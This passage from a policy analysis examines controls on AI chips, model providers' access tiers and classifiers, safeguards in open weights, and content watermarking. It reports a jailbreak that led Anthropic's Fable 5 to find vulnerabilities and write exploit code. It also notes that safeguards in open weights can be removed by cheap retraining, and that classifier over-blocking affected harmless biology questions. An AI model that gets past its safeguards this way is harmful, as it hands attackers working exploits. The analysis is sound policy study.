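The August draft, with its clause on kill switches, appeared about four weeks after the summons. Huizenga may have added the clause partly to answer China's charge, but American companies also objected to kill switches, so the timing doesn't show whom he meant to reassure. The clause did not satisfy Beijing, which protested again when the three chip bills entered the Senate package (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

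*The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, in DQ India, accepts that companies have good commercial reasons to verify locations, but argues that a government mandate would make American control over the technology look deeper and raise doubts about its security. Buyers may well care who ordered the check, but records from NVIDIA's own tool are also available for BIS audits, so a Malaysian data centre that distrusts Washington would have some reason to distrust either kind of check.

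### Fleet Intelligence becomes compulsory

NVIDIA presented its tool in December 2025 as "opt-in" software for managing data centres. In May 2026 it made the tool generally available for free as Fleet Intelligence, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). Customers can use it to monitor their chips' health and check that nobody has altered the software. It also uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

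NVIDIA counted more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs under the tool at the end of November, though many owners may have installed it for health monitoring, such as spotting overheating chips. The count shows that a free management tool can attract users, but it is much weaker evidence that those users wanted their chips tracked.

NVIDIA tightened its monitoring requirements in stages. In early November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. On November 30, NVIDIA announced that it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) noted that the company gave no start date.

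The requirement applies only to neoclouds, so it does not cover a shell company that claims to run a private data centre for its own business. NVIDIA's site visits could catch some of these buyers, but only if inspectors chose to visit them.

The tool was one of several changes, most of them institutional. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, NVIDIA created the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to both Huang and the board. It also said it would apply BIS's new rule on remote access to chips worldwide. Huang added in his written statement to the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that the board had set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls, and that the company had a new vice president of global intelligence.

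Separately, NVIDIA began demanding that neoclouds provide customer lists before it allocated chips to them, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report in The Information. NVIDIA declined to comment. Unlike a ping, a customer list can show who is using the chips, although a neocloud could leave names off it.

Huang told the senators that NVIDIA had developed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling". He said the problem was too complex and needed industry and government to work together. Huang was facing hostile questions and had an obvious interest in sharing the responsibility, but CSET and CSIS, which had no such interest, had reached much the same conclusion.

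### Why NVIDIA acted when it did

The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* (2025) recounts that Huang told reporters in May 2025 there was "no evidence" of chip smuggling to China. By December 2026 he was defending NVIDIA's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that lawmakers were investigating over possible diversion of chips to China. Senators also questioned him about an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, which drew much more attention to the affair than an ordinary smuggling case would receive.

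On December 1 Huang spent 11 hours in a closed interview with two House committees. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on one of them, said afterwards that Huang had admitted under oath that some NVIDIA chips had reached China (Gioino, 2026, *Jensen Huang admits some Nvidia chips ended up in China*). Megaspeed is also a foreign neocloud, the type of customer that NVIDIA's new requirement covers.

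Three explanations for the requirement seem plausible: the tool was cheap and ready, Congress was about to legislate, and NVIDIA needed to respond to a scandal. The order of events helps a little in choosing among them.

| Date | Pressure on NVIDIA | Status of the tool |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Tracking bill before the House | Optional |
| March 2026 | Super Micro indictment and 42–0 committee vote | Optional |
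| July 2026 | Bill enters the Senate defence package | Optional, free to customers |
| Early November 2026 | Scrutiny of smuggling through Southeast Asia | Reportedly needed for partner status there |
| November 30, 2026 | Huang due before Congress the next day | Required for all non-US neoclouds |

The scandal best fits the date when NVIDIA began requiring foreign neoclouds to use the tool. The tool's technical form cannot explain the timing by itself, because NVIDIA had already had the software for almost a year. The bill cannot explain it by itself either, because NVIDIA kept the tool optional for eight months after a unanimous committee vote.

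But the scandal might have produced something different without the other two causes. If NVIDIA had not already built the tool, it could have announced only new staff and promises. The bill gave it a reason to choose tracking, because Commerce might later accept a system that was already running as a way to comply. Carmakers responded to a similar threat in the 1980s, when they lobbied for seat-belt laws to avoid installing air bags. All three causes may have been necessary, and by late November they all pushed in the same direction, so we can't tell from a single case how much each one contributed.

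NVIDIA's market power probably mattered as well. Neoclouds want more of its chips than it can supply, so most have little choice but to accept its terms. A chip designer facing more competition might lose customers by demanding the same terms, so this case is a poor guide to how quickly a built-in control would spread in an ordinary market.

NVIDIA could also act without any device. It stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to its spokesperson, a month after Commerce investigators asked for its sales records and six months before it announced the tracking software. A company can put a customer on a block list in a day. The list could prevent further sales, but NVIDIA could not use it to locate the chips Megaspeed already had.

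Comparing NVIDIA with AMD, its main American rival in AI chips, would help separate the causes, because AMD faces the same bill but not the Megaspeed scandal. If AMD soon introduced a similar requirement, the threat of legislation would look more important. The scandal would look more important if AMD waited for the law.

If Congress passes the bill with its list of options, the Commerce Department will have to choose among devices, auditors and attestations for the same chips and the same purpose. Its final rule would be the first direct evidence of which kind of control a government prefers when the law permits either.

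## Controls run by cloud services and model providers

A company that rents out chips or sells access to a model can refuse a customer's later requests, whereas a chip designer loses most of its power over a chip after selling it. The cloud or model provider can therefore add a control without redesigning a chip or persuading customers to install anything.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that governments use companies that supply computing power as intermediaries, much as they already use banks to look for money laundering and airlines to check passengers' identities. The companies would protect AI systems from theft and attack, keep records of who uses their chips, verify what customers say about their work, and cut off customers who break the rules. The proposal was meant to help enforce rules on AI developers, not to replace those rules.

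### What a provider can see and do

A *compute provider* rents out chips on which customers run their own software. A *model provider* runs the model itself and sells its outputs, so it sees very different things from a compute provider.

| Point of control | Compute provider | Model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Account opening | Name, address, identity documents, internet address | The same, plus professional credentials for restricted models |
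| Payment | Card, bank and tax details | The same |
| Size of the job | Number and type of chips, hours used, power, network traffic | Number and length of requests |
| Prompts and outputs | Normally hidden | Visible to the provider's software |
| Suspension | Cut off the chips | Close the account, block a request or send it to a weaker model |

Account details are the easiest of these to fake. For the largest customers, Heim and colleagues suggest copying banks' "enhanced due diligence", which can include commissioning an intelligence report on who really owns a company. Checking every customer this way would be expensive, but few rent enough chips to train a leading model.

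Billing records are much harder to fake, because the provider itself counts the chips and the hours. The provider can also use them to calculate the largest training run a customer could have done on its chips, without seeing the customer's code. A customer who rents 1,000 H100 chips for 30 days can perform at most about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, roughly a quarter of the EU's threshold for extra duties. But a customer who split a larger run among ten providers could pass the threshold without any of them knowing. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to keep records in a standard form, so that somebody can add them up.

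It is harder to tell what kind of job a customer is running. Heim and colleagues warn that even the 5% error rate that software has reached in tests may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Suppose 10 of 1,000 large jobs are training runs that the law requires customers to report. Software that is right 95% of the time would flag nine or ten of them and about 50 of the others, so roughly five in six flags would be wrong. Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare what they are doing, checking those declarations with the software, and having people follow up the doubtful cases.

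Cloud companies usually design their services so that they can't read a customer's code or data. They could cut off a customer but would not know which model the customer was running. A model provider knows which model is in use and can read the prompts, since every prompt passes through its own systems. Controls run by model providers are therefore better at stopping misuse, but they are also more intrusive.

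### What companies have built since 2024

Compute providers have done less than the proposal envisaged. Its case study was an American order, since revoked, that required cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access to chips partly overlaps with that order.

Model providers have gone further. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, now sells one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone. Mythos 5.2 is for organisations that apply and pass a check. When Anthropic launched the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026, it described Fable's main safeguard, which works roughly as follows:

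1. Separate AI systems called classifiers examine each exchange for signs of hacking, dangerous biology or chemistry, or "distillation" (copying the model's abilities into a competing one).
2. If a classifier finds any, a less capable Claude model answers instead, and the service tells the user.
3. Anthropic keeps all the traffic for 30 days, so that it can look for attacks spread over many requests.

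Security specialists who need what Fable refuses can apply for one of three levels of access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out.

| Level | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organisations that protect systems | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
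| Specialized | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

An individual has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation can still get Red Team access if it has been registered for a year, has two certified testers and can show a recent report or client reference. Reviewing this evidence takes judgement, so this part of the system is more like a licensing office than a device.

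Other parts are fully automatic. If an organisation on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its limit of 75 people, including administrators, everyone in it loses the special access, which could stop their work until the organisation is back within the limit.

OpenAI has a similar programme but was quicker to open it up. In April 2026, only about 40 organisations had access to Anthropic's first restricted model, Mythos Preview, while OpenAI was adding levels to its programme for verified users, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI checks applicants' government IDs. Since September 1, individual members have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential tied to a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Those without one keep their accounts but return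 to ordinary access.

The programmes have since become more alike. OpenAI's is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. The companies seem to have arrived at much the same combination of identity checks, tiers and account security within a few months, while Congress has spent 19 months on chip tracking.

### Fast to install and fast to withdraw

A control of this kind reaches users almost as soon as the provider adopts it. Every Fable 5 user had the classifiers from the first day, whereas a control built into new AI chips would take about nine months to reach half of the world's AI computing power. The Fable 5 case fits Weinberg's argument about the number of decisions better than any of the hardware cases, since one company made a single decision and its users had nothing to install or disconnect.

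The same feature makes the service easy to shut off. On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everybody because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A user's internet address may suggest a country but doesn't establish citizenship, so an identity check can enforce a nationality rule only if the provider has recorded each user's nationality.

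The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which also sells access to Claude through its cloud service. The researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests to get past the safeguards, and Fable 5 had then identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days.

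The suspension probably did little for security. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models and the task, so a competitor or a government laboratory could check it. If the finding is right, the suspension barely hindered attackers while depriving ordinary users of their best model for almost three weeks.

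The flaw was easier to fix than one in a chip might be. Anthropic wrote a fix in about two weeks, and it reached every user at once. However, the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming.

A worse flaw would be a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour and work for anyone who learned it until Anthropic noticed. Before the launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one for a bounty and did not succeed, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them first.

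### Where a provider's control ends

A provider can refuse only its own customers. If Fable refuses a request, the user can try another company's model or an open-weight one, so the refusal matters only to the extent that Fable is better at the dangerous task than the best model without such safeguards. Anthropic accepts this reasoning in its proposed scale for rating jailbreaks, where the first criterion is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools. The other criteria are how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with, how much work an attack would still take, and how easily others could find the method. A refusal that stopped something serious in June 2026 may stop very little a year later, once weaker models have caught up.

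A provider can also change its control without notifying users, as Fable's first week showed. In its launch announcement, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever a classifier sent a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation to the weaker model. But Fable 5 also downgraded some requests about advanced AI development without notice. Anthropic disclosed this only in a 319-page safety document, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A researcher who tested the model on such work could easily have underestimated its abilities.

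Users complained, and the day after the launch Anthropic said it would make these downgrades visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". The correction depended on somebody reading the document. Nothing in the technology would stop a provider from quietly weakening a safeguard, and users would have less reason to notice, since people rarely complain when a model answers their question.

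### Who decides who is a legitimate researcher

Under these arrangements, a private company decides which security testers and biologists may use the most capable tools in their field. OpenAI's decision depends partly on an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a reasonable aim that a rejected applicant would find very hard to dispute. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply to Anthropic after seven days.

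The company may also have mixed motives. Anthropic defended downgrading AI-development requests by saying that its terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing AI systems, and that it did not want to help America's adversaries catch up in chips and software. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, replied that a leading company that wanted to slow AI's self-improvement should stop using its own best model for that work and let everyone else have it. Howard has a point, because a restriction that binds competitors but not the company that wrote it is hard to distinguish from an ordinary attempt to gain commercial advantage. Vipra worried that governments would use chip controls for other purposes, and a company can do the same with its classifier.

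The retained data raises a similar concern. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, by Forrester, a consultancy that advises business customers, says that "safety monitoring" and "potential government visibility" are now "adjacent concepts".

The case for leaving the decision to the company is that it knows its own model best and can act in hours. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic tested whether the underlying model could predict how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The model did better than specialised ones, although nobody had trained it for the task. Few outsiders could have discovered this before the launch. Anthropic responded by blocking nearly all biology requests. By contrast, a Commerce Department rule on chip tracking would take up to a year even after Congress passed the law.

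This is a strong argument for letting the company decide first, but a weaker one for giving it the final decision. Anthropic can understand what a model can do without knowing whether a particular laboratory in Nairobi is what it claims to be, and a national health ministry may know that better. An outside body could hear appeals afterwards without delaying the original block.

A provider's discretion can also restrain a government. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to give the US Department of War full access to Claude because it objected to terms that would have allowed mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which limited military agencies' and contractors' use of its products. Some people will see this as a useful check on state power, and others as a company overruling an elected government. This political dispute became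 public because a contract negotiation broke down, but a classifier setting could have decided the same question with much less public attention.

Access is also unequal between countries. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company extended Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Most countries probably still had no organisation with access. After the June suspension, American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. Anthropic and the US government now jointly review every application for Specialized access, so an Indian company that wants to use it to test India's power grid needs a review involving a foreign government.

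Biologists of all nationalities had a long wait for access to Anthropic's more capable models. In August, the company was still limiting biology and chemistry researchers to its less capable Opus models while it set up an access programme with the US government. Organisations can now apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval rates by country and by size of organisation would be a better test of how fairly a company applies its eligibility rules than the rules themselves.

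### Bans, appeals and wrongful refusals

Anthropic publishes counts of the accounts it closes. The first two rows of this table come from Anthropic (2025) and a later update of the same page. The third row comes from No AI Lockout, a campaign on behalf of banned users, which relays the company's figures.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
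| July–December 2024 | 1,100,000 | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |

In total, Anthropic banned about 3.24 million accounts and reversed 4,200 of those bans, or 0.13%. Users appealed fewer than 4% of the bans, so 0.13% is not the error rate. If the users who appealed were typical of everyone banned, about 110,000 bans were wrong. The number could be much lower, since an innocent user has more reason to appeal than a spammer who can open another account. It could also be higher, because Anthropic judges the appeals itself and may reject some valid ones.

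The counts are an even weaker measure of harm prevented. Bans more than doubled between the first and second halves of 2025, which could be due to more abuse, better detection or more users. One person may hold hundreds of the banned accounts, and a ban for serious misuse counts the same as one for using Claude from a country Anthropic doesn't serve.

They also leave out how much harm a ban does. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a post from April 2026, a user at an agricultural business says the whole organisation lost access. Its administrators couldn't see the bill because the ban covered their email addresses, and the business did not know whether its questions about fertiliser or GPS satellites had caused the ban. The account is unverified and one-sided, so it shows at most what such a mistake would be like for the people affected. But an organisation-wide ban appears as only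 one entry in a table, although hundreds of people may lose a week's work.

Anthropic's main figure for refused requests is that Fable 5's classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The burden on users was very uneven, since a virologist would have triggered the classifiers almost every time, while a novelist might never have done so.

The best evidence of wrongful refusals is the later correction. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a new classifier, introduced on August 7, cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests, mainly by letting through everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. By the company's later standard, most of the biology requests it had been diverting were harmless. Anthropic had expected this and said so. It preferred a blunt safeguard to delaying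 the model by weeks or months, which seems defensible for a product that most people use for other things.

Anthropic publishes some figures because the law requires it. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) follows templates set by European regulation, which should make it easier to compare with other companies' reports than a page whose contents Anthropic chooses. The Digital Services Act covers only some of Anthropic's services.

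A provider could measure wrongful refusals fairly easily. It already keeps Fable's traffic for 30 days, so it could draw 1,000 blocked requests at random and have independent experts judge whether they were harmless. The experts could perhaps be the outside assessors who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. If they found 600 harmless, the true share among all blocked requests would probably lie between 57% and 63%. Users would have to accept strangers reading some of their prompts. Measuring how often dangerous requests get through would be much harder. If one in 100,000 of the requests that got through was dangerous, a random sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain none.

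## Safeguards in model weights and marks on AI content

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer block requests as a model provider does, so any protection has to be in the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call the decision to publish one-directional, because a company can open a closed model later but can't recall one that people have downloaded. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes weights itself.

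### Three kinds of safeguard

Most developers use refusal training. They show a nearly finished model many dangerous requests, reward it for declining, and adjust the weights until it declines reliably, but the dangerous knowledge stays in the model.

Data filtering removes dangerous material from the training text before training begins. Tamper-resistant training is meant to set the weights so that retraining the model on the missing subject is slow.

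People who hold the weights can weaken or remove all of these safeguards by modifying the model. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found that defences added after the main training largely failed. Tse and colleagues note that customising a model for a harmless purpose can also erode its refusals, so a hospital that retrains a model on its own letters could weaken them without noticing.

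### Leaving the dangerous material out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, changing only the training text. They wanted models that knew ordinary biology but little that would help someone make a biological weapon. Their filter worked as follows:

1. A program searches each document for warning terms such as "pathogen". About 92% of documents contain too few to matter and stay in.
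2. A small AI classifier reads the rest and estimates how likely each is to contain unwanted material.
3. The filter removes the documents that score above a threshold.

A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed everything the first step had flagged. The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons. Such tests can mislead, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and they also made a version with the choices hidden. In that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

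The team then retrained the models on the missing subject to test how much training the safeguard could withstand. It held up well for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand.

But those other safeguards were very weak. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would take less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues had expected suitable data to be harder to get than computing. The documents and questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble.

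Even so, only one person has to strip a model's safeguards, because, as Tse and colleagues point out, that person can republish the result for everyone else. A thief who defeats one car's immobiliser still has to steal the next car, but a modified model can be copied for almost nothing.

Maiwald and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that predict how proteins behave. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering them out made the models worse at viral proteins and barely affected their performance on others, but restoring the lost ability in the largest model cost only about $80. On one measure, retroviruses alone accounted for more than three-quarters of that model's decline, so the average overstates how much filtering weakened it on other viruses.

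Filtering has two other limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user supplies, for example through a web search. Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs particular documents to learn a laboratory technique, but can learn a tendency such as rudeness from almost anywhere in the data.

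### Making knowledge harder to restore

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology, a closely related subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as poor at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was less effective, producing a model equivalent to an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computing power.

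Rathi and Radford found that models trained on data with medical content filtered out learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, even though their lack of medical knowledge might be expected to make such questions harder to recognise.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. They then measured how much medical text it took to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one.

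| Model size (parameters) | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed after filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The rising ratio is encouraging, but even 20 times as much data is still a small amount. The largest model trained on about 20 billion tokens, so 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of its training data, or roughly the text of 15 to 20 books. Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 2,700 times as many as the largest model in the table. Whether the ratio keeps rising at that scale matters much more than its present value.

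Filtering out medicine also shows how a thorough filter would hurt honest users. When Rathi and Radford asked their largest filtered model common health questions, its answers were about a tenth as likely to be correct. A developer that removed virology as thoroughly would make its model far less useful to vaccine researchers. Biologists who use Anthropic's models can apply for access to a less restricted one, but such an exception wouldn't help if the model had never learned virology.

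Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that might help by confining risky knowledge to a small part of the model during training. The developer can delete that part before publishing the weights and keep a complete version for trusted users, though someone would have to decide which users to trust.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and rising capability

Several leading developers say they filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 was unusual because the company published scores with and without its safeguard.

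*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. K3 also completed a simulated attack on a small company's network in one of ten attempts. K3 was well behind the best American models at the time.

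Moonshot then found that K3's successor got better at hacking the longer it was trained, even though nobody had set out to teach it to hack. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company traced the ability to security material in the model's general training data and to security exercises in a later stage. Moonshot removed both and kept ordinary programming tasks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results on the company's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

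| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from one model to the next. The removal reduced that increase by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

By two estimates, the safeguard set the model's hacking ability back by a few weeks. Moonshot released K3 on July 16 and K3.1 Pro on October 23, 99 days later. If the score had risen steadily in between, the safeguard's 9.5-point effect would equal about 16 days of progress. That probably understates the delay, because points tend to be harder to gain near the top of the scale. Assuming steady growth in the odds of solving a task, instead of in the percentage, gives about 27 days.

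The safeguarded model was still far better at hacking than the older one. To keep hacking ability from rising, Moonshot would have had to remove much more, and still more for each later model. That could be very difficult without harming the product, since fixing a flaw takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting it. The comparison with *Deep Ignorance* is also inexact. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a further-trained version of K3, so the new model started with whatever K3 had already learned, while O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning of training.

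Moonshot aimed only to keep an open model from advancing what AI can do in hacking, not to prevent any rise in ability. It said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This comparison is somewhat generous to Moonshot because the providers of closed models can refuse an attacker's requests, so other open models are a better benchmark. An attacker could choose DeepSeek's open model, which scored 4.7 points higher than K3.1 Pro, so the release probably added little to what attackers could do. Without the removal, K3.1 Pro would have scored 4.8 points above DeepSeek's.

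A developer can also gain time by delaying the release of a model's weights. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk and planned to publish them about two weeks after launch, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That delay is close to the lower estimate of the time gained by Moonshot's removal. Waiting does not make the model worse for honest programmers. In the meantime, the company can refuse dangerous requests while defenders use the model to find and repair flaws.

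### Whether restricting open models would help

If safeguards in open weights only work for a time, a government might prefer to restrict the release of the most capable models. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, by Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that this could make AI less safe. Most countries can't train an advanced model. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, with GPUs available in 30 of them. For many governments and companies, adapting someone else's open model is the most realistic way to have a system they control.

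Gomes argues that this demand would persist if governments restricted open models without offering an alternative. Users would turn to unofficial copies, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western regulation, and officials would see less of what users were doing. Gomes compares weights to the encryption software that the United States tried to keep from spreading in the 1990s. Both are files anyone can copy, unlike the centrifuges that nuclear inspectors count.

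There is good evidence that people evade restrictions, but it doesn't show that restrictions make things worse overall. Gomes cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that staff were using public AI tools that their organisation prohibited. This shows that people break workplace rules, but it is little evidence about the effects of a ban on publishing weights. Chip smuggling is more relevant, but a restriction can reduce an activity overall even if some people evade it. Immobilisers reduced total car theft in the Netherlands even though some thieves moved to unprotected cars.

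The comparison with encryption is also imperfect, because a competent programmer could write encryption software, while very few companies can train a model like Kimi K3. If they all kept their best weights private, nobody would have a file to copy until another developer caught up or someone stole the weights. Tse and colleagues' point about irreversibility is another reason for caution, since a government that wrongly delays a model can allow it later.

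Gomes is more convincing about restrictions by a single country. Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM all come from Chinese companies, so an American ban on publishing weights would not apply to them. Users elsewhere would probably switch to those models, and American officials would have less influence over how the Chinese developers protected them.

Gomes proposes leaving weights open and putting controls, such as FlexHEG, in the hardware. But Gomes notes that people can already run smaller open models on consumer machines, and controls on data-centre chips would not reach those users. Ansari's survey also suggests that the more ambitious hardware controls still need years of research.

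Gomes accepts that access limits can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and sees promise in restrictions that come with subsidised access to monitored cloud services. The paper therefore makes a good case against broad restrictions that leave poorer countries with nothing. It is much less convincing against a short delay for the few models that would be much more capable than those people can already download.

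### How marks on AI content work

Open weights also make it harder to tell which pictures and text came from AI. A watermark in an image consists of tiny changes to the pixels, and in text it can be a slight preference for certain words. One common method uses a secret key to split the possible next words in half and makes the model choose from one half more often. Someone with the key can then detect the watermark by counting the favoured words.

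Ordinary text of 200 words would contain about 100 favoured words. If the watermark raises that to 130, the probability of getting so many by chance is less than one in 50,000. In a 20-word message, the same preference would produce 13 favoured words instead of 10, which happens by chance about 13% of the time. Text watermarks therefore work much better on essays than on short social media posts. Rewriting the text also weakens them.

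A signed provenance record is a statement attached to a file about where it came from. An image generator or camera notes the tool and the time, calculates a digital fingerprint of the picture, and signs the whole statement with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, and if someone changes the picture, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in the record. The record can hold much more information than a watermark but is easier to lose. A screenshot copies the picture without the record, and a website may discard the record when compressing an upload.

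A company that runs a model on its own servers can add either kind of mark to everything the model produces, but someone who runs an open model at home can leave the marks out. Tse and colleagues add that users can strip or get around a marking method built into the weights, and conclude that open release "fundamentally undermines" reliable labelling.

### From a mark to a label people see

A promise by AI companies to mark their images counts only as adoption. Deployment depends on a series of companies to add the marks, preserve them, and show viewers a label. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of AI images are marked when they are made, that platforms preserve half of those marks, and that they show viewers a label for half of the marks they preserve. Viewers would then see a label on only 15% of AI images.

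China's 2025 labelling rules, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act legally require at least some companies to mark or disclose AI content. Global Privacy Control worked better than Do Not Track because it had legal force. Legal force could also matter for platforms, because preserving provenance records takes some work and brings in little money.

The law can do less about people who intend to deceive. Banknote detection works because central banks print the pattern on real notes, so a forger who copies a note copies the pattern too. But a forger using AI to make images can choose a generator that adds no mark.

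Wide use of labels could make unlabelled fakes more believable. Suppose 10% of the pictures on a platform come from AI, and 80% of those carry a visible label. Only about 2% of the unlabelled pictures would then be AI-made, so viewers would have good reason to trust an unlabelled picture more than before. But that 2% would include most of the AI pictures made to deceive.

Signing genuine photographs might therefore help more than marking artificial ones. A newspaper has a reason to keep its records intact, and a forger can't sign a picture as the newspaper without its key.

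## How fast the institutional alternatives have spread

On November 16, 2026, BIS filed a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting large numbers of advanced American chips abroad, and the rule took effect three days later. By then, Congress had spent 18 months on chip tracking without passing a law. By those dates alone, the institutional rule advanced much faster than chip tracking, although the loophole it closes had been open for years and BIS may not have enough staff to enforce it.

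### What the remote-access rule requires

A Chinese company could not buy the most advanced American chips without a licence, but it could legally rent the same chips in a Malaysian data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts such rentals. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will supply "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers companies whose parent company is headquartered in one of those places.

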